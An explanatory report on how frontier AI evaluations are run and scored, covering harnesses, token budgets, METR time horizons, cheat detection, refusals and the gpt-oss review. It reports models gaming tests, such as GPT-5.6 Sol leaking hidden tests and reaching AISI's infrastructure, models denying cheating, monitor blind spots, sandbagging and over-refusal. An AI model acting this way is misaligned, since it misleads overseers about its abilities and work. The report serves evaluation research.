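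In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher looked at the question again with newer versions of both harnesses and a new task suite. The harnesses were compared by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizons for each. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7%. Claude Code therefore looked about the same as ReAct, and Codex looked somewhat worse than Triframe, though neither difference was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against Codex than the November result, although the two tests used different models.

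Judging by the transcripts, a popular product might not help because people mostly use these products interactively and can step in when something goes wrong, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

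The researcher also considered whether the test had been unfair to the products. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. METR's adaptations of both products were still rough, and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might have made better use of Codex than standard GPT-5 did.

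OpenAI's contrary evidence comes from GPT-5.5 on the company's own cyber ranges. The model did better when its harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction, typically by replacing earlier steps with a summary. Testing it without compaction would have underestimated its capabilities on these ranges.

This is evidence that one harness feature helps, but it doesn't show that Codex as a whole is better than METR's harnesses. In November 2025, METR had also tried a simple harness with automatic compaction, and it too seemed to do worse than METR's usual harness, which METR had spent much more time improving. Both findings may be right, because compaction should help most on tasks that outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once, and attacks on a whole network are more likely to do that than many of METR's tasks.

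For a claim about what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can do, 2 hours 42 minutes remains the better estimate, because a poor result in Codex doesn't invalidate a better one in another harness. The figure of under an hour is relevant if the claim is about what Codex can do unattended. OpenAI's request for a baseline is compatible with METR's practice as long as evaluators can still report a higher score from another harness. They should also report how many harnesses they tried, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

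### Scores that keep rising with the budget

One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, raising the token budget on AISI's ranges from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An auditor who stopped at 10 million would have found that no model could complete the attack, but that result would have held only for that budget.

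A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a fixed token budget mostly affects the longest tasks. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A small budget can leave results on short tasks unchanged but make every long task look impossible.

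Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. These horizons use an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours as of May 2026, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation and much less certain than the increase itself.

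The budget also affects comparisons between models. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget understates their lead. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Giving every model the same budget makes conditions equal, but the size of the gap between models still depends on the budget chosen.

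AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, shows how a test's token limit could affect a decision about safeguards. Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. An attacker could afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular recommends calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per attempt, a model that succeeds only 5% of the time costs $200 per success, which many attackers could also afford.

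Extra tokens help more in some evaluations than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
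|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per task. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models stopped improving within a budget of only 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems.

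Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from the generous rules. The gain averaged 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they weren't. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, so a model could benefit from guessing several times. Such feedback is realistic in cybersecurity, where a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a person asking a difficult chemistry question may have no way to pick the right answer out of several.

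Deciding when a score has stopped rising also takes some judgement. McFadyen and colleagues measure how much the score increases over the last doubling of the budget and convert this to a rate per tenfold increase:

growth rate = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

Under one criterion, a curve has levelled off when it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. But one model had 430 runs on the benchmark under one feedback rule, so two late successes would be enough to count as continued growth. An auditor who uses this criterion should check how many runs produced the result before calling a score a meaningful lower bound.

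### Why METR treats scores as a rough upper bound

METR often starts from a particular danger and asks whether the evidence rules it out. In its November 2025 report, METR asked whether another six months of development at OpenAI could lead to AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or to "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run without human control.

METR first projected the time horizon forward to April 2026. It combined plausible estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models, and assumed that the company might have had a similar model internally 60 days earlier. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, but METR set its upper bound at 20 hours because other reasonable methods gave somewhat different answers.

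METR then argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be too unreliable to pose either danger. A tenfold speed-up would require people to spend at most a tenth of the time they used to spend on the work. METR thought that, in at least some areas, just reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes people more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. Rogue replication would require a model to carry out complex operations reliably while law enforcement and fraud teams tried to stop it.

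This method lets an auditor reach a conclusion without a precise score, provided the estimate is far enough below the dangerous level. When METR left out seven faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, its estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. But a higher starting estimate would also raise the projection, so the margin was smaller than the gap between 5 and 20 hours suggests.

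The method also depends on models doing no better in the real world than on tests. In METR's experience, they usually did worse. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, when models had time horizons of about an hour, METR found that AI gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity benefit, even on short tasks.

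One of the main time-horizon researchers, writing for METR (2026), gives a likely reason. Developers can train their models on any task that a computer can grade, and they do so extensively. Test tasks also tend to be well defined and self-contained, while an employee often has to work out what a vague request means or understand a large existing codebase.

AISI's lower bound and METR's upper bound are compatible. AISI's concerns how much better a model could do on the test with more resources, while METR's concerns how much of the test performance carries over to real work. The same score can therefore understate what a model could do on the test and overstate what it could do in real work. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, it expected the model to improve further with more than 100 million tokens, but noted that its ranges lacked security features found on real networks. Because the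 score can be off in either direction, an auditor can't tell from it alone whether the model's real ability is higher or lower.

METR's upper bound therefore requires a test that gets close to the model's best performance. METR tried to check this by giving GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget up to then, and by trying two other harnesses. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, without verifying it, that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

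MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a model can do in use, because their tasks tend to be ones that people can specify precisely and mark automatically. In their project's first study, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, of which $25 went on development. This one success shows that agents can complete some of the messy tasks that benchmarks leave out, though it doesn't show that benchmarks would have predicted failure.

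METR's projection seems to have held for OpenAI's next models. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 6 hours, or 13 if cheating counted as success. But the test suite was becoming too easy to put an upper bound on a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few tasks that the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate extended to 60 hours.

By June 2026, METR could not give a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so heavily on how it counted cheating. R&D World reported that METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion can't have rested on the score alone, so to judge it, readers need to know what other evidence METR used.

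### When a score is enough to act on

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) draws on September 2024 interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The paper reports that all of them used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a better score was often enough to show progress, and one interviewee said a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People in product and policy roles usually wanted more evidence before making an important decision. One became "very nervous" when colleagues proposed launching a model because of a benchmark score.

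The interviewees were more likely to reject a model for a low score than to approve it for a high one. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score instead allows a developer to release a model without stronger safeguards. A weak harness or a small budget also produces low scores, so an auditor has reason to demand more evidence about elicitation when the score is low. The study can't show whether auditors do this, because it was small, all the interviewees were in the United States, and they mostly discussed choosing and improving models.

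Koyejo explains the split by saying that product and policy decisions need a certificate, a score whose level predicts how a system will behave in use. A company can run a pilot before it commits to a model, but a regulator often can't. The regulator also has to expect developers to optimise for whatever score it writes into a rule. If the score is misleading, the people harmed may have had no part in choosing the test.

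Someone also has to decide what score is good enough. In other fields, standards bodies often get experts and affected groups to agree on requirements, which evaluators then test against. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI companies skip this agreement, design their own evaluations and describe them in the language of standards, which makes political choices about acceptable risk look like technical findings. A company can also choose the benchmarks that suit it, because many are available and there is little consensus about which to use.

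The confusion between benchmarks and standards is older than the current AI industry. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman, a researcher at Bell Labs, shared a set of 1,800 handwritten characters with other laboratories in the 1960s. The set was useful for checking claims. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy got only 19.6% on it. Highleyman called his data a "temporary standard" and warned that a formal one should be more complete, but researchers kept using it because it was available and others had used it.

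Abdu and Jacobs's criticism applies more to the step from a score to a decision than to the score itself, and it doesn't imply that companies' scores are wrong. Highleyman's data shows that a shared test can expose weak claims before anyone has agreed on a proper standard. OpenAI hopes its playbook will inform national and international standards, though the company has an interest in how evaluators test its models. In the playbook, it mostly asks for disclosure of the claim, the setup and the checks behind a result, which would also make developers' own claims easier to examine. The playbook doesn't set a score at which a model counts as safe.

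## How cheating, refusals and broken tasks are counted

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It solves four honestly, fails three, and passes the other three by cheating, for example by finding the expected answers in the scoring files and copying them. The same transcripts produce a score of 40% (4/10) if the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, 70% (7/10) if it counts them as successes, and 57% (4/7) if it discards them.

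Counting cheats as failures assumes the model would have failed those tasks without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest. This last assumption is doubtful because models probably cheat more on tasks they can't solve honestly, which would make the remaining tasks easier than the full suite.

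METR normally counts cheats as failures, and OpenAI does the same in at least one of its tests. In PostTrainBench Lite, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an agent has to train a small model to do better on a benchmark. A second model checks for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data, and any attempt it classifies as cheating scores zero. A developer and an auditor who share this rule can still disagree about which runs were cheats, and a few runs can greatly affect the result.

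### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is especially sensitive to a few results because of how METR calculates it. To work out how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. The model then attempts each task about six times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

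METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people a time t. METR (2026) gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

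Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. METR computes the confidence interval by bootstrapping over families, tasks and attempts.

A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks whether its time horizon is 10 hours or 30, so METR's estimate depends mainly on the long tasks, where the model passes some and fails others. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 8 hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours, so any horizon beyond that is an extrapolation. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

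A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon by hours. Claude Opus 4.6's was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the suite. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks in a set called RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the results, and reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

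### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness.

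| How METR counted the cheats | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure describes tasks at least nine times as long as any in the suite. The 11.3-hour figure may not be a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as a success.

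The choice of rule also changes how the model compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and so could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion therefore depended partly on data from the company being evaluated.

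OpenAI summarises METR's findings in its system card but gives none of the three figures. It suggests the model may cheat because it follows instructions better and was trained to be more persistent. Persistence is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI's internal tests also linked it to an increase in some kinds of misbehaviour. Better instruction following is less convincing, because METR's definition of cheating includes breaking the rules of the task.

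The scoring rule made less difference for earlier OpenAI models than for GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives the model a horizon of 5.7 hours when cheats count as failures, well behind Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Counting cheats as successes raises GPT-5.4's horizon to 13 hours, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. But a fair comparison would apply the same rule to both models.

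For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheats as successes raised METR's estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. The difference came from 14 runs, about 4% of those METR checked. The estimate rose by a factor of about 1.4, compared with about 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. More frequent cheating probably explains part of the growth in this factor. The suite also contributes, because a few extra passes on the longest tasks move the curve much further when a model already passes most of the others.

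### How evaluators find the cheats

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes METR's first two methods for detecting cheating. On RE-Bench, staff read the runs with anomalously high scores. That doesn't work on HCAST, another of METR's task sets, because many of its tasks can only be passed or failed, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to review. METR also tried both methods on the same set of RE-Bench runs and found five real cheats in total. The search for high scores missed two of them and the model missed one, so METR warned that it might be significantly underestimating the amount of cheating.

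By November 2025, METR was using a monitor based on GPT-5. It flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. Without the reviewers, METR would have disqualified nearly twice as many runs. The monitor also caught 95% of a set of known cheats by other models, but that figure may be too high because the set contained only cheats that people had already found.

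To measure how many cheats a monitor misses, researchers need runs in which the model is known to have cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such runs for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. If the right answer to a problem is 2, for example, the changed test may demand 3. The model's instructions take priority over the tests, so any pass is a cheat. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short, self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. METR's longer tasks are probably more like the SWE-bench tasks.

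Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model checked had tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. It also has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

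Reasoning traces had seemed more useful in an earlier trial with o3. OpenAI ran a METR classifier on the traces from 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back the 15 most suspicious, plus 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. The classifier was therefore reliable on the traces it rated most suspicious, but a random sample of 10 is too small to estimate how many cheats it missed.

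Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. In one METR task, the agent often wrongly assumed it had been given the answers to some programming problems, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating but acknowledged the label was debatable, since there were no answers to read. Another task allowed only a few operations from a software library, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting a weak scorer or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its cheating count.

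### How prompts change the amount of cheating

Cheating rates depend on the test as well as the model. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%, although METR had found record levels of cheating on its own suite. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate.

Zhong and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated. Their loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the test files alone. The strictest told it to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference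 to scores on the original, solvable tasks.

The wording mattered less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model submit a phrase to ask for human help lowered the rate to 9%. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

METR had little success using prompts to stop o3 from cheating on a single optimisation task. It tried four additions to the instructions, with 20 runs each. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Zhong and colleagues may have had more success because they gave the model an acceptable way to stop, whereas METR only told it what to avoid or why the work mattered.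 The tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

An evaluator can also restrict access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped models from editing them, though a model could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where it could see the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used a different harness for them.

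A developer and an auditor who use different prompts may therefore see different amounts of cheating and, under METR's standard rule, report different scores. Evaluators also learn more by preventing cheating than by choosing how to score it afterwards. If the model in the ten-task example had attempted the three disputed tasks honestly, the evaluator would know where between 40% and 70% its score falls.

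### Broken tasks

An agent may fail a task because the instructions are ambiguous, because it lacks a tool that the task requires, or because the scorer rejects correct work. An evaluator who doesn't notice the problem will count the run as an ordinary failure. When METR reviewed failed runs by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in tasks that the model failed. The comparison with GPT-5 hardly changed, since that model's time horizon also rose by about 28%.

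Broken short tasks can have the opposite effect and make a strong model's 50% horizon too long. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so even a few such failures flatten the curve. No task is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the other end, and the point where the curve crosses 50% moves towards longer tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

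Broken tasks matter even more when an evaluator estimates a model's 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time. If 2% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect model can't score above 98%, and METR notes that every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. To measure this horizon, METR would also need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than its whole suite contains.

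Evaluators repair or drop faulty tasks, but this also changes what the suite measures. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also added 73 tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the repairs from that of the new tasks. OpenAI dropped OPQA, one of its tests of whether models can help improve AI, partly because some of the problems were unsolvable under test conditions.

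A broken task can also provoke cheating. By mistake, AISI once set up a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around this by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. An evaluator should leave such a run out of a capability score, because nobody could have passed the task, but the run is still evidence of how the model behaves when it can't succeed honestly.

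### Refusals

Refusals also make a capability score depend on the counting rule. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous biology questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if they are left out. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the model knows, since the questions it refused may be harder or easier than the rest. To get a reliable estimate, the evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with because it can look like an ordinary wrong answer.

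Leaving out blocked requests can also bias a measurement of behaviour. In METR's experiment with o3, OpenAI's systems occasionally rejected a prompt as a possible breach of OpenAI's usage policies, and METR reran it. METR noted that these rejections might have been more common when o3 was cheating, which would make the reported cheating rates too low.

In a safeguard test, refusing a dangerous request is a success. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so developers also need to test models on harmless requests, where a refusal counts as a failure. OpenAI runs both kinds of test for biology. GPT-5.4 avoided unsafe answers on 95.5% of prompts about research that could also be misused, but avoided unnecessary refusals on only 69.6% of harmless prompts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 91.1% and 98.9%. Judged only on avoiding unsafe answers, the newer model would simply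 look worse.

*Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how Anthropic misread a bias score because its models weren't answering the questions. The company was using the Bias Benchmark for QA, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. Scores run from −1, for answers that strongly go against stereotypes, to 1, for answers that strongly follow them, and 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the team thought it had made progress. Then one of the benchmark's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering. They weren't, and with no answers leaning either way, the score was 0. Anthropic described the results as technically unbiased but completely useless. Reporting the share of questions answered next to the bias score would have revealed the problem.

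## How results are translated between developer and auditor

Before a developer and an auditor can use each other's results, they have to check that the results mean the same thing. They may have defined a refusal differently or run the model with different settings. They may compare scores with different baselines (the results of people or other models on the same test) or use different thresholds for concern. They may also assume different threat models, which describe who might misuse the model and with what skills and resources. Any of these mismatches can make two sound results look contradictory.

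In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how people with different aims work on the same material. They studied a natural history museum at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 20th century. Its director wanted animal specimens as evidence of how environments shape species, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted money. Star and Griesemer called the shared specimens, field notes and maps "boundary objects". Each group can use a boundary object in its own way, but all of them treat it as the same thing. The museum's collectors did not need to share the director's theories as long as they noted where and when they caught each animal, because the director could do little with a specimen that lacked this information.

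Benchmark scores can work as boundary objects too. A developer may use a score to show progress while an auditor uses it to judge a danger, and they don't have to agree about the danger as long as the score is properly labeled. A score needs a more detailed label than a skin does, because an auditor who reruns a test produces a new score, so the label has to explain how to repeat the measurement.

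### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could retrain such a model to remove its refusals or add dangerous skills, and OpenAI could not withdraw it. Before the release, OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether a retrained version could reach the "High" capability threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity.

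OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI retrained its own model as an attacker might. The assumed attacker is technically skilled and has a large computing budget, strong training infrastructure and the means to collect specialist data. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It also trained a biology version to browse the web and gave it data from human experts, and trained a cybersecurity version on hacking challenges. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version reached High capability.

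Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, details of the training data and results from trying the method on an older model, o4-mini, and let them question the paper's authors for an hour. According to METR, which worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI wanted recommendations about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and only ones it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

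METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model reads a laboratory protocol containing a serious error and a description of what happened when someone followed it, then explains how to fix the procedure. OpenAI used 108 of these questions and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them to provide a baseline. METR focused on this test because o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so an error in that evaluation could have changed the overall assessment.

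| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA | Corrected the test and reran all models |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computation during the test | Did this for one test |
| State the computing power, expertise and data that a low-resource attacker would have | Defined the threat model in the paper |
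| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for "High" and reasons for using ProtocolQA | Gave a reason for using ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

The earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models' performance. In the corrected results, every model scored below both the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus answers (54%). The correction therefore helped OpenAI's case for release, although an outside critic had recommended the change.

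OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counted 8 and considered another, the one about criteria, partly addressed, which may explain the whole difference. Neither count shows how fully OpenAI complied. For example, METR listed the third recommendation in the table as implemented, although OpenAI had supplied the plots for only one test. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

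METR and OpenAI never settled which results would put a model in the High category. METR asked for criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". It defended its use of ProtocolQA by saying that the test measures error detection, which its other tests could not. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

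OpenAI's two answers are compatible, because its framework treats test results as indications and bases the decision on an overall judgement. But they leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion. A model that scored 48% on ProtocolQA would beat the median expert baseline but not the consensus baseline, and only OpenAI would know whether the difference mattered. Beating one baseline is evidently not enough, since every model beat the human average of 40% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

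The missing criteria also weaken one of OpenAI's main arguments. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already classed as below High. An auditor with access to both models could check that comparison but not OpenAI's classification of o3, which had beaten experts on most of the biology tests.

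OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get from existing open-weight models. It compared the models under different settings. On a set of long biology questions, for instance, OpenAI ran Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 without web browsing or malicious retraining, while gpt-oss had both. This probably lowered the other models' scores, so gpt-oss would probably have stood out even less under equal conditions. A mismatch in settings is less of a problem when readers can tell in which direction it biases the result.

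METR thinks developers should ideally publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, a developer could update its thresholds regularly, provided it showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal alignment tests on the other's public models. These tests measure unwanted behaviour rather than ability. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Both used the other's API, with some external safety filters relaxed so that the tests could run.

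OpenAI mostly used fixed sets of prompts, which tested whether a model obeys its system message when a user tries to override it, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) and avoids stating false facts. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. OpenAI also ran 13 agentic tasks that tempted the model to scheme, for example by breaking a promise to a supervisor or claiming to have finished an impossible job. It ran each task 100 times and found almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

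Anthropic relied mainly on an AI auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without refusing. Starting from 250 short instructions, the auditor invented situations and played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model it was judging. On most measures, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with serious misuse, such as planning terrorist attacks, when the system prompt encouraged cooperation. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

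The two reports seem to disagree about which company's models refuse more because the companies counted different kinds of refusal. OpenAI counted factual questions that a model declined because it was unsure of the answer, and found that the Claude models refused as many as 70% of factual questions in some tests, while o3 refused far less often. Anthropic counted refusals of requests that posed little risk, and found them in about 4% of conversations with o3 and less than 1% with Sonnet 4.

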